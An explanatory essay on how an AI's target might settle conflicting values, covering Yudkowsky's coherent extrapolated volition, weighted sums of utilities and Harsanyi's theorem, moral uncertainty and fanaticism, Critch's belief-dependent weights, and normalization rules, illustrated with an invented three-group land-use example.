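# Procedures for settling value conflicts in what an AI is built to pursue

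## What does it mean to settle every conflict of values?

People who share an AI system will sometimes want it to do incompatible things, and one person can have conflicting values. Anyone who builds a powerful system therefore has to decide how it handles these conflicts. That decision is part of choosing the *AI target*, which is what designers build an AI to pursue. Getting the AI to pursue that target is a separate engineering problem. Broadly, designers can either let the AI act only where the values it serves agree, or give it a procedure that always returns a decision, however deep the disagreement. Economists, voting theorists and moral philosophers developed most of these procedures, largely for other purposes.

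Developers already choose how to settle value conflicts, usually without describing the choice that way. In a common method of training language models, human annotators compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers then fit a single scoring function to all the comparisons and train the model to score well on it. Some annotators disagree because they hold different values, not because one of them made a mistake. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that in those cases the fitting step reduces conflicting judgments to one collective preference and obscures the rule used to do so.

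### Acting only on agreement

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal for an AI that acts only on agreement. He wanted a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to start from what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.

Yudkowsky's simplest illustration of extrapolation involves a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his *volition*. In a harder case that follows the same pattern, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and Fred himself thinks hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful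 Fred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky names three ways extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* means that the extrapolated person might want any of several things, and nobody can predict which. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. He would accept a short-distance wish once he heard the explanation, but a long-distance one would still make no sense to him.

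Action requires *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, when those wishes have little spread or muddle and strong disagreement does not counter them. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as those people care more or have thought the matter through. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less.

The standard for acting on coherence deliberately requires less consensus to keep the future out of some narrow region than to steer it into one. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken an instruction to do something faster than an instruction not to. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% probability that people's remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but is probably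 a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The AI is to leave options open where wishes diverge and wait for people to decide. In a remark on the proposal's page at LessWrong, an online forum, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" describes the parts of an extrapolated volition on which the AI may act, and does not mean that the whole will be coherent. If a volition could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable routes to them open and not choose. If the extrapolation as a whole proves too chaotic, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, for instance by a controlled shutdown. In the 2004 essay he writes, "Forcing a confident answer is a huge no-no". He would allow the AI to extrapolate somewhat further in search of agreement, and to try one alternative order of evaluation. If it still finds no agreement, it should conclude that humankind does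 not want anything in the relevant sense.

He did expect much agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation should reduce all of these. Some people who share some of his aims have criticized that expectation. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that the 2004 proposal still defines correctness as what humanity would want, so applying that standard requires solving the entire extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the proposal as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. The guidance that the AI company Anthropic has written for its model Claude is similarly cautious. The passage in *It’s a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* provides for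 the case in which there is neither a universal ethics nor a "privileged basin of consensus".

Yudkowsky also calls spread, muddle and distance ad hoc, and within two days of drafting the essay he had decided that the rules about coherence might not belong in the AI's starting design. He worried that a requirement to compromise is very hard to remove by compromise, so a strong enough win might need the power to rewrite the starting rules outright. He left both positions in the published text, so the account of coherence is best read as a sketch of a design.

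### Coherence already weighs people

Yudkowsky's proposal considers how strong and how muddled preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so it is neither a unanimity rule nor majority voting with a high threshold. He writes that a strong, unmuddled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled one among 60%. He gives no formula. If influence were headcount multiplied by strength, each member of the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as each member of the 60% to prevail. Since he also wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create, a smaller ratio might be enough to block action. Any version requires comparing how much one person wants something with how much another opposes it.

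Somebody also has to decide how much each person counts. Yudkowsky counts every living human equally. A comment on his later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists alternatives: equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, weight in proportion to current influence in the world, equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, or weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these stands out enough to end the argument, and that seems right. We can't choose between them by looking for agreement among extrapolated wishes, because the amount of agreement depends on whose wishes are included.

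The weighing does not reliably protect minorities either. Yudkowsky considers a humanity in which 80% of people form one coherent bloc and 20% form another. He sees a real possibility that the larger bloc would vote to disenfranchise the smaller, but still thinks it dangerous for programmers to tinker with the design to prevent this.

The later restatement also contains a case in which holding back doesn't help. In its main example, people coherently want not to be turned into paperclips but differ over pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the pizza. In the other case, two people both want juice, but the person bringing it can bring only one kind. If there is a kind they both like, that person should bring it. If there is none, Yudkowsky suggests finding a kind that one of them likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and flipping a coin or something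 similar to decide who wins. The coin flip settles a conflict that remains after looking for agreement, because bringing nothing would be worse for both. People can each choose their own pizza toppings, but many decisions, like the one about juice, require a single choice for everyone.

### Forced resolution

*Forced resolution* means using a procedure that returns a decision for every set of options, however deep the disagreement. A *party* is whatever the procedure represents, such as a person, a group, or a moral theory that an undecided person finds partly convincing. Each party has a *weight*, its share of influence, which can be set by headcount, by someone's credence (degree of belief) in a theory, or by stipulation.

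In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, the idea most closely resembles two conditions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. *Universal domain* requires a rule to accept every logically possible combination of individual judgments. *Ordering* requires it to produce a social ranking that is complete, meaning that every pair of options is compared, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A rule that meets both conditions will find a top option in any finite list, or a tie that a coin toss can break. Forced resolution is a weaker demand, since a procedure can pick something from every list without following any consistent ranking.

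A procedure that must resolve every conflict can still select inaction, if inaction is one of the options and is assessed like the others. Yudkowsky's AI would instead hold back because the disagreement itself ran too deep. There are serious arguments for such restraint where mistakes are hard to undo.

### Three groups and a tract of land

The following *three-group example*, including its figures, is invented. An AI must decide how to use some newly reachable land. It can keep the land wild, allow sparse settlement, or build densely. The population it serves consists of three groups, and each has scored the options from 0 (its least favourite) to 100 (its favourite).

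| Group | Weight | Wild | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 35% | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 100 | 45 |

The weights are shares of the population. Suppose also that further information or reflection would not change the groups' wishes. An AI following the 2004 proposal would then find no coherent wish for any of the three uses, because each has strong opponents.

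On the weakest interpretation, the scores are *ordinal* utilities, which record only the order in which a party ranks the options. Group A's 100, 10 and 0 could then just as well be 3, 2 and 1. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why averaging such numbers is meaningless. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

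*Cardinal* utilities also record how large the gaps between options are. The standard way to measure the gaps, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took up in 1944, uses *lotteries*, which pick an option at random with stated probabilities. The encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, whose odds are adjusted until she no longer minds which she gets. If she stops minding when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. It scores 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The two scales carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, because the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

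The scores in the three-group example are cardinal in this sense. C's 45 for Dense means that C is indifferent between Dense for certain and a lottery with a 45% chance of Sparse and a 55% chance of Wild. Likewise, A is indifferent between Sparse, which it scores at 10, and a lottery with a 10% chance of Wild and a 90% chance of Dense. B is indifferent between Sparse, which it scores at 20, and a lottery with a 20% chance of Dense and an 80% chance of Wild.

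Assigning numbers like these requires each party to be able to compare all the options and to have no circular preferences. Real people's preferences are sometimes circular. Yudkowsky's restatement on Arbital includes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, which no utility scale can represent. The wilderness example also gives each group a single set of preferences, whereas real wilderness lovers would disagree about how bad a few farms would be.

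The measurements so far don't allow a *comparison between persons*. Two travellers can have identical preferences over the three cities, and over lotteries between them, while one finds Cardiff "a dream come true" and the other just "the best of a bad lot", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. In the land example, too, each group has its own scale. A's favourite and B's favourite both score 100 only because of how the scales were set. C's scores could be changed to 1,000 for Sparse and 450 for Dense, and they would describe C exactly as well.

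Different rules require different kinds of comparison between people. A rule that adds up gains and losses requires comparing *units*, such as whether A's loss in moving from Wild to Sparse is larger than C's gain from the same move. A rule that favours whoever is worst off requires comparing *levels*, such as whether A under dense settlement is worse off than B with the land left wild. The entry on social choice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to the absence of any such comparisons. It also notes that their plausibility depends on what welfare is, since private feelings are harder to compare than, say, access to resources.

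One test, Pareto efficiency, requires no comparisons between people. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes some party better off and none worse off, and an outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no such change is possible. Hardly anyone defends passing up an available Pareto improvement. In the three-group example, however, the test eliminates no outcome, because A loses by any move away from Wild, B by any move away from Dense, and C by any move away from Sparse.

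Lotteries add options but do not help here. A party values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of its scores weighted by the probabilities, so a coin toss between Wild and Dense is worth 50 to A, 50 to B and 22.5 to C. Groups A and B want opposite things and together make up 80% of the population. Both would rather toss the coin than accept sparse settlement, which looks like the natural compromise, while C would much rather have sparse settlement. No lottery over the three uses is a Pareto improvement on any other. Multiplying A's scores by 26, B's by 17 and C's by 20 gives each use a total of 2,600, so every lottery over them also totals 2,600, and a Pareto improvement would have to raise that total. Any decision about this land, random or not, therefore leaves some group worse off than another available decision would have.

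Settling the matter therefore requires a further principle, and the main candidates fall into four families. A weighted sum multiplies each party's utilities by its weight, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. This first requires a *normalization*, a rule for putting the parties' utilities on one scale. A bargaining solution starts from a *disagreement point*, the outcome assumed to follow if the parties reached no agreement, and chooses according to what each party gains over it. In a moral parliament, each party has delegates in proportion to its weight, who negotiate and then vote on its behalf. Yudkowsky later considered this arrangement for his own proposal. Voting rules use rankings, or lists of the options each voter approves of, and take no account of how strongly anyone feels. Procedures from all four families can produce an answer for the land, but they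 do not all produce the same answer from the same table.

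## What does a weighted sum of utilities assume?

A weighted sum gives each option a single score, and the AI picks the one with the highest score. The score is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where each w is a party's weight and each u is that party's utility from the option.

In the three-group example, keeping the land wild scores 45, which is 45% of A's 100 plus nothing from B or C. Dense settlement scores 44, with 35 from B and 9 from C. Sparse settlement scores 31.5. The AI therefore keeps the land wild, but the margin is only one point, so a small change to the weights can change the choice.

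| Weights of A, B and C | Wild | Sparse | Dense | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 45 | 31.5 | 44 | Wild |
| 44.5%, 35.5%, 20% | 44.5 | 31.55 | 44.5 | Tie |
| 44%, 36%, 20% | 44 | 31.6 | 45 | Dense |
| 36%, 28%, 36% | 36 | 45.2 | 44.2 | Sparse |

Moving half a percentage point of weight from A to B produces a tie, and moving a full point switches the choice to dense settlement. Sparse settlement wins only if C's weight rises from 20% to about 35% while the ratio of A's weight to B's stays the same. Each group's preferences are the same in every row. A census error or a decision about whether children count could shift half a point of weight.

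C's scale matters in the same way. Its scores run from 0 to 100 only by convention, and if they ran from 0 to 112, Dense would score just over 45 and win. Multiplying a party's utilities by a factor has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its weight by that factor. As *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes, one can therefore absorb the weights into the utilities and work with a plain sum. So a weight of 20% has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scales.

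### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding utilities needs a justification, because one could instead multiply them or look only at the worst-off party. Utilitarians had summed well-being since Bentham, but Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that neither Bentham nor Mill gave a reason for doing so. The economist John Harsanyi gave one in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

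His theorem has three premises:

- Each party ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires. The ranking is complete and transitive. It is continuous, which roughly means that no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough probability of it could never be offset. And it satisfies *independence*: anyone who prefers x to y also prefers a 30% chance of x to a 30% chance of y, if the other 70% is the same in both cases.
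- The overall ranking, on which the AI acts, meets the same requirements.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity. If every party finds two lotteries equally good, they are equally good overall. If some party prefers one of them and no party prefers the other, the preferred one is better overall.

Any overall ranking that meets these conditions maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with a positive weight for each party.

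The land example shows why. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth use, a patchwork that A scores at 50, B at 50 and C at 22.5. Each party gives the same score to a coin toss between Wild and Dense, so every party is indifferent between the patchwork and the toss, and by unanimity the AI must be too. Because the AI also follows expected utility theory, it must value the toss, and therefore the patchwork, halfway between Wild and Dense. The same reasoning applies to any two outcomes and any probability, so whenever one set of utilities is a mixture of two others, its overall value must be the same mixture of their overall values. Only a linear function has this property. It multiplies each party's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results, plus a constant that makes no difference to the choice.

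The argument rules out a bonus for equality. A designer might want to value the patchwork above the halfway point because it treats A and B alike, but would have to violate unanimity or expected utility theory to do so. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this to Yudkowsky's proposal and concludes that designers should drop the equality term. It adds that intuitions about how to distribute good things may be poor guides to distributing utility. This warning is fair, because a sum of utilities already favours sharing bread if a second loaf does less for someone than the first. The theorem excludes only a further preference for equal utilities.

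### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi showed that the overall ranking must use some weights, but he "does not identify the weights" (Peitler and Schlag, 2024, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*). Any positive weights satisfy his premises, whether a planner gives A 98% and the others 1% each or weights everyone equally.

Even a complete record of the AI's preferences might not be enough to determine which weights it used. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, explain that the weights are unique only if, for each party, there is some pair of lotteries between which that party has a preference and every other party is indifferent. The land example doesn't meet this condition. Multiplying the groups' scores by 26, 17 and 20 and summing them gives all three uses the same total, so adding these numbers to the weights of 45, 35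 and 20 raises every use's total by the same amount. As shares, the new weights are about 43.6%, 31.9% and 24.5%, and they rank all lotteries over the three uses in the same order as the old ones. The two sets of weights could still produce different rankings in some other decision.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection. Harsanyi's proof finds weights for one fixed set of preferences, so the weights can change when the preferences do. A planner could count a person for less because her tastes had changed and still satisfy every premise at each moment, but no utilitarian would accept that. d'Aspremont and Mongin prevent this by requiring one consistent rule across all the ways of writing the parties' preferences as utilities. They then add *anonymity*, under which swapping the parties' utilities makes no difference, and this makes all the weights equal. Anonymity is attractive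 when the parties are individual people, but it presupposes a common scale. Swapping A's 100 with B's 100 changes nothing only if both numbers stand for the same amount.

Sen and John Weymark, another economist, also deny that the theorem supports utilitarianism, even in a weighted form. Utilitarians add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi added up numbers that represent choices between lotteries. These numbers may not match well-being. For example, if C enjoys taking risks, its 45 for Dense could understate how well dense settlement would suit it. Suppose C's well-being under Dense is 60% of the way from its worst outcome to its best. The weighted sum of well-being would then be 47 for Dense and 45 for Wild, reversing the choice.

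According to Greaves, Harsanyi never quite engaged with this. Sen wrote that there was "no obligation to talk about V-values only", his term for utilities measured by lotteries. Harsanyi replied that calling anything else welfare would be a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what would make one improvement in a person's well-being twice as large as another, so the word "well-being" could refer to any of several scales. In her view, Harsanyi chose one of those scales and proved something about it, and the quarrel is a "semantic storm in a teacup". But she accepts that his premises establish only weighted utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, also find his arguments for summing compelling.

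Greaves may be right about the history of the word, but a designer would still have to choose how to measure utility. If the AI is meant to respect how people trade off risks, the designer has good reason to use utilities measured by lotteries. If it is meant to make people's lives go well instead, C's taste for gambling looks like the wrong thing to measure.

### The same rule for moral theories

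A person who is unsure which moral theory is true can treat the theories as the parties. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* under the name *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option measures how strong the reasons for choosing that option are if the theory is true. For each option, the person multiplies each theory's score by her credence in that theory and adds the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. The arithmetic would be the same in the land example if the three groups were theories and the weights were one person's credences.

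MacAskill and colleagues argue for the rule partly by comparing it with simpler ones, such as following whichever theory seems most likely. In one of their cases, Susan is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. One option is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong either way. If "right" scores 0, "slightly wrong" −5 and "extremely wrong" −100 (invented figures), the third option has an expected score of −5 and each of the others −50. The third option looks like the sensible choice even though Susan is certain it isn't the best one, and she would never choose it by following the theory she finds most likely.

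They also argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. Another of their characters, Sophie, is unsure whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about the facts about chickens or the moral standard for personhood. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

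Nobody can look up how much each group of people ought to count. When the sum is taken over theories instead, the weights are a person's credences, which are supposed to be based on evidence and argument. But credences are rarely precise to within half a percentage point, and a difference that small would be enough to change the result for the land. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would need adjusting for imprecise credences. The rule also still requires a common scale, and Newberry and Ord (2021) observe in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that no method of comparing choiceworthiness across theories is widely accepted.

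### Small weights and enormous stakes

*Fanaticism* occurs when a party of small weight dominates a decision by claiming enormous stakes. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, under which lying scores +9.99 and keeping quiet scores 0. He gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist theory under which lying is never permissible. If the absolutist score for lying is minus infinity, its expected score is also minus infinity, so under a weighted sum Doug must keep quiet and let the ten people die.

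Large finite scores can cause the same problem as infinite ones. With an absolutist score of −1,000, utilitarianism contributes about +9.89 and absolutism contributes −10, so the total is still slightly negative. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Even if someone had very little credence in this theory, it could determine most of what they do. The same can happen when the weights are assigned to people instead of theories. If a new party with 0.1% of the weight scored sparse settlement at 20,000 and the other uses at 0, it would add 20 points to Sparse and decide how the land is used.

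The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested two responses. Doug could accept the conclusion, however strange it seems, or he could give absolutist theories no credence, or only an infinitely small one. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. They object to the first because Doug should also have some credence in an absolutist theory that forbids letting the ten people die. Keeping quiet then carries a chance of an infinitely bad result too, and the expected scores can no longer be compared. Giving absolutism no credence would mean that no evidence could ever change Doug's mind, and it seems overconfident about a view that Kant apparently held.

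Their main reply is that the problem is not unique to morality. Ordinary expected utility has the same problem when someone gives a tiny probability to an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. That is a good reason not to single out moral uncertainty for criticism, but it doesn't help anyone who must build a system that acts. The standard remedy is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. They think capping makes the value of present choices depend oddly on what has already happened, and leads to bizarre recommendations when the total is close to the cap.

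They also offer replies that depend on how Doug compares the theories. He could treat absolutism as only ranking his options and use a voting rule for it. Or he could assume that the two theories agree about how bad a lie is but disagree about the value of lives. Saving lives would then be vastly important to the utilitarian and almost negligible to the absolutist, so Doug should lie. He need not be sure which comparison is correct. On their figures, lying is the better option if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

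These replies work in Doug's case by changing the scale on which the absolutist's claims enter the sum. A weighted sum alone does not protect against a party whose claims are large enough. That protection has to come from a cap or a normalization, which the designer must justify separately.

### The pull towards extremes

A weighted sum of utilities can rule out a compromise no matter how the parties are weighted. For example, two parties might have three options. One option gives them utilities of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.45. If the weights sum to 1, one party has a weight of at least 0.5, so its favourite option scores at least 0.5, while the compromise always scores 0.45.

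There is a strong argument for rejecting the compromise, even though doing so looks like a serious flaw in a rule for settling conflicts. An even lottery over the two extreme options gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it to the compromise, and choosing the compromise would mean passing up a Pareto improvement. The utilities already account for any dislike of risk because they come from choices between lotteries.

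A better compromise, giving each party 0.55, would have the highest weighted sum whenever both weights were between 45% and 55%. Susan's middle option beat the others because it was nearly as good as the best on each theory. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper about machines that serve several owners, Critch (2017) shows that if a machine serving two parties can randomise between policies, a policy is Pareto efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. A weight of zero is allowed, so a policy that ignores one of the two owners counts as Pareto efficient. Critch remarks that two nations would be unlikely to agree to such a policy.

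The reply defends passing over the 0.45 compromise, but not the rule's failure to favor a coin toss over the two extreme options. With equal weights, the extreme options and the lottery all score 0.5, so the rule gives no reason to toss the coin. With weights of 51% and 49%, it gives the larger party everything. Many people think a coin toss is fairer than handing an indivisible good to one of two equal claimants. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 on these grounds, and Greaves lists him among those who doubt that an impartial ranking has to obey expected utility theory. If Diamond is right, the premise that the AI's overall ranking must satisfy independence is too strong, and the main argument for adding utilities fails.

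The pull towards extremes also explains why the land decision is so sensitive to the weights. A tiny change of weight switches the choice straight from A's favourite use to B's, which takes A from 100 to 0 and B from 0 to 100. The same change would hardly matter if it only moved the decision from Wild to a slightly less wild use. Sparse is not a poor compromise like the 0.45 option, since no lottery over the other uses would suit C as well. The sum passes over it because the groups that would lose by it have too much weight.

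### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far the parties have disagreed about what they want but not about what will happen. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem fails unless every party and the overall ranking use the same probabilities.

In an example from Critch, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot will first see the cake through a sensor. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both would like the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects a utility of 27 from that policy, compared with 20 from an even split.

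A robot that averaged the two owners' forecasts would put the chance of red at 50%. The bet would then be worth only 15 to each owner, so the robot would split the cake even though both owners want the bet. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this problem extends beyond averaging. If a group derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its utilities only from their utilities, then under mild further conditions it will sometimes choose an option that every member expects to be worse than another, unless one member's values always prevail. In the 1990s Philippe Mongin reached a similar result without assuming that the group pools beliefs and values separately. As Peitler and Schlag summarise it, when beliefs differ as well as tastes, an overall ranking cannot both respect unanimity and maximise expected utility on one set of probabilities. They add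 that later authors avoid this conflict by weakening one of those two requirements.

Critch keeps unanimity and gives up fixed weights. He proves that a Pareto efficient policy must use each party's own beliefs to calculate how well an action serves that party, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the machine then observed. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If the event occurs, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the parties' shares become 0.75 and 0.25. If it doesn't, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, and the shares become 0.125 and 0.875. If the parties hold the same beliefs, their shares never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

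The proof relies on an imaginary decision-maker who is unsure which of two worlds she is in. In one, things work as Alice believes and Alice's utilities are the correct ones to pursue. In the other, the same is true of Bob. The starting weights are her probabilities for the two worlds, which she updates on evidence. Her best policy is also the Pareto efficient policy for Alice and Bob. With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so the robot gives her the whole cake. A robot with fixed weights would not carry out that bet. It would split the cake if Alice's weight were between a third and two thirds, and otherwise favour the same person whatever the cake's colour.

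Even a small difference between forecasts can change what the AI does. Suppose the AI orders a survey before deciding about the land, and the result has no bearing on what anyone wants. If A had given the actual result a 48% chance beforehand, while B and C had given it 50%, A's weight falls from 45% to about 44%, and the AI builds densely.

Critch describes the shift in weights as settling a bet, which suggests that it is fair, since people who knowingly make a bet have little ground for complaint when they lose. He assumes, though, that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob had seen something that Alice had not, she ought to revise her forecast before betting on it. Critch also warns that parties may have reasons to misstate their beliefs. Mongin and d'Aspremont, whose argument Greaves reports, would object to the appeal to unanimity itself. They think individuals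 deserve deference about their own tastes but not about the facts, and Alice and Bob both want the bet only because they hold contradictory beliefs about the sensor.

Critch's bargain seems reasonable for two informed owners of one robot. It is much harder to justify for people who made no forecast, such as later generations who would live with dense settlement because group A had misjudged a survey. A moral theory also doesn't become less plausible because its adherents predicted a sensor reading badly. Fixed weights forgo some expected gains, but that is probably the smaller problem when the parties could not have agreed to the bet.

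## How are different utilities put on one scale?

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so if a function u describes a party correctly, ku + c does too, for any positive k and any c. The choice of c doesn't affect the order in which a weighted sum ranks the options. For example, adding 50 to all of group B's scores adds 17.5 to the total for every use of the land. The choice of k can change that order, so the sum is undefined until somebody chooses a unit for each party.

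Normalization puts the parties' utilities on one scale by dividing each party's utilities by some quantity s. The AI then maximises the weighted sum w₁u₁/s₁ + w₂u₂/s₂ + … + wₙuₙ/sₙ. A party's effective weight is w/s, so a larger s gives it less influence. Most proposed rules calculate s from the party's own scores, using their maximum, minimum, mean m, or spread around the mean.

| What the rule equalises | s for each party | Wild | Sparse | Dense | Choice |
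|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max u − min u | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.44 | Wild |
| Variance | √(average of (u − m)²) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.03 | Dense |
| Gap between best and average | max u − m | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.76 | Dense |
| Gap between average and worst | m − min u | 1.23 | 0.71 | 1.06 | Wild |

Totals in the table are comparable only within a row. The groups' scores already ran from 0 to 100, so the first row repeats the earlier result of 45 to 44 on a smaller scale. Equal variance divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which is about 45.0, 43.2 and 40.9 for the three groups. These differences are small, but they have the same effect as changing the weights from 45%, 35% and 20% to about 43.5%, 35.2% and 21.3%, which is enough to switch the choice to dense settlement.

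Economists know the equal-range rule as the zero-one rule, and Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories in 2000, describing it as a principle of fair competition. The two rules at the bottom of the table began as objections to it. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that one could just as fairly set each person's worst option at 0 and the sum of all their utilities at 1, which amounts to equalising the gap between average and worst. Andrew Sepielli later asked why Lockhart didn't equalise the gap between the average and the best. According to *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post on these methods, that gap measures how much an agent ignorant of its own utility function would give up to learn it.

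### Anchoring the scales on a shared judgement

A designer can instead anchor the scale to something the parties agree on. If all three groups thought a clean water supply mattered equally to each of them, s could be the utility each group gets from it. This looks less arbitrary than dividing by a standard deviation, but it works only if different anchors give the same answer.

MacAskill and colleagues show how anchors can conflict. Prioritarianism, unlike utilitarianism, gives extra weight to the badly off. In this example, it does so by adding up the square roots of people's lifetime well-being. Annie and Betty will each live nine more years if they get a drug. Under both theories, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one more life looks like a natural common unit. If both have lived 16 years, saving Betty is worth 25 − 16 = 9 under utilitarianism and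 √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both have lived 64 years, the values are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

The choice of anchor can also largely determine which theory prevails. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. If a designer makes the theories agree about worlds containing one person, then in a world of billions the stakes are far larger on the total view than on the average view, and the total view nearly always prevails. If the designer makes them agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view nearly always prevails. In a case worked out by Brian Hedden and quoted by MacAskill and colleagues, a unit of total well-being is equated to a unit of average well-being. An agent should then quadruple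 a population of six billion, even if this halves average happiness, unless she is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view.

### The argument for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, answer Sen and Sepielli by proposing a standard for choosing among statistical rules. This standard, *equal say*, is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They write mostly about moral theories but think the reasoning also applies to people.

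Some rules fail this standard in simple cases. Suppose one party scores four options at 100, 100, 100 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 0, 0 and 100. The second set of scores is the first reversed, so there is no obvious reason for either party to count for more. But the gap between best and average is 25 for the first party and 75 for the second, so equalising that gap gives the first party three times the influence. Equalising the gap between average and worst gives the second party three times the influence.

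Equal range treats these two parties alike, but it favours a party that sorts everything into two classes. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying, and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have the same range over all possible options, the absolutist theory treats lying as being as bad as the utilitarian theory treats forcing ten billion people into agony. She should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. Equal variance reduces the absolutist's influence, because scores at the two ends of a scale have a larger standard deviation than scores clustered in the middle.

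Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then give two formal definitions of equal say. The first measures how far a party's scores are from uniform, since a party that gives every option the same score has no influence. It treats the party's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space and takes the distance to the nearest set of uniform scores. That set gives every option the party's mean score, m, so the distance is the square root of the sum of (u − m)² over the party's scores u. For a fixed number of options, this is proportional to the standard deviation. Under this definition, parties have equal say when their distances are equal, which happens exactly when their variances are equal.

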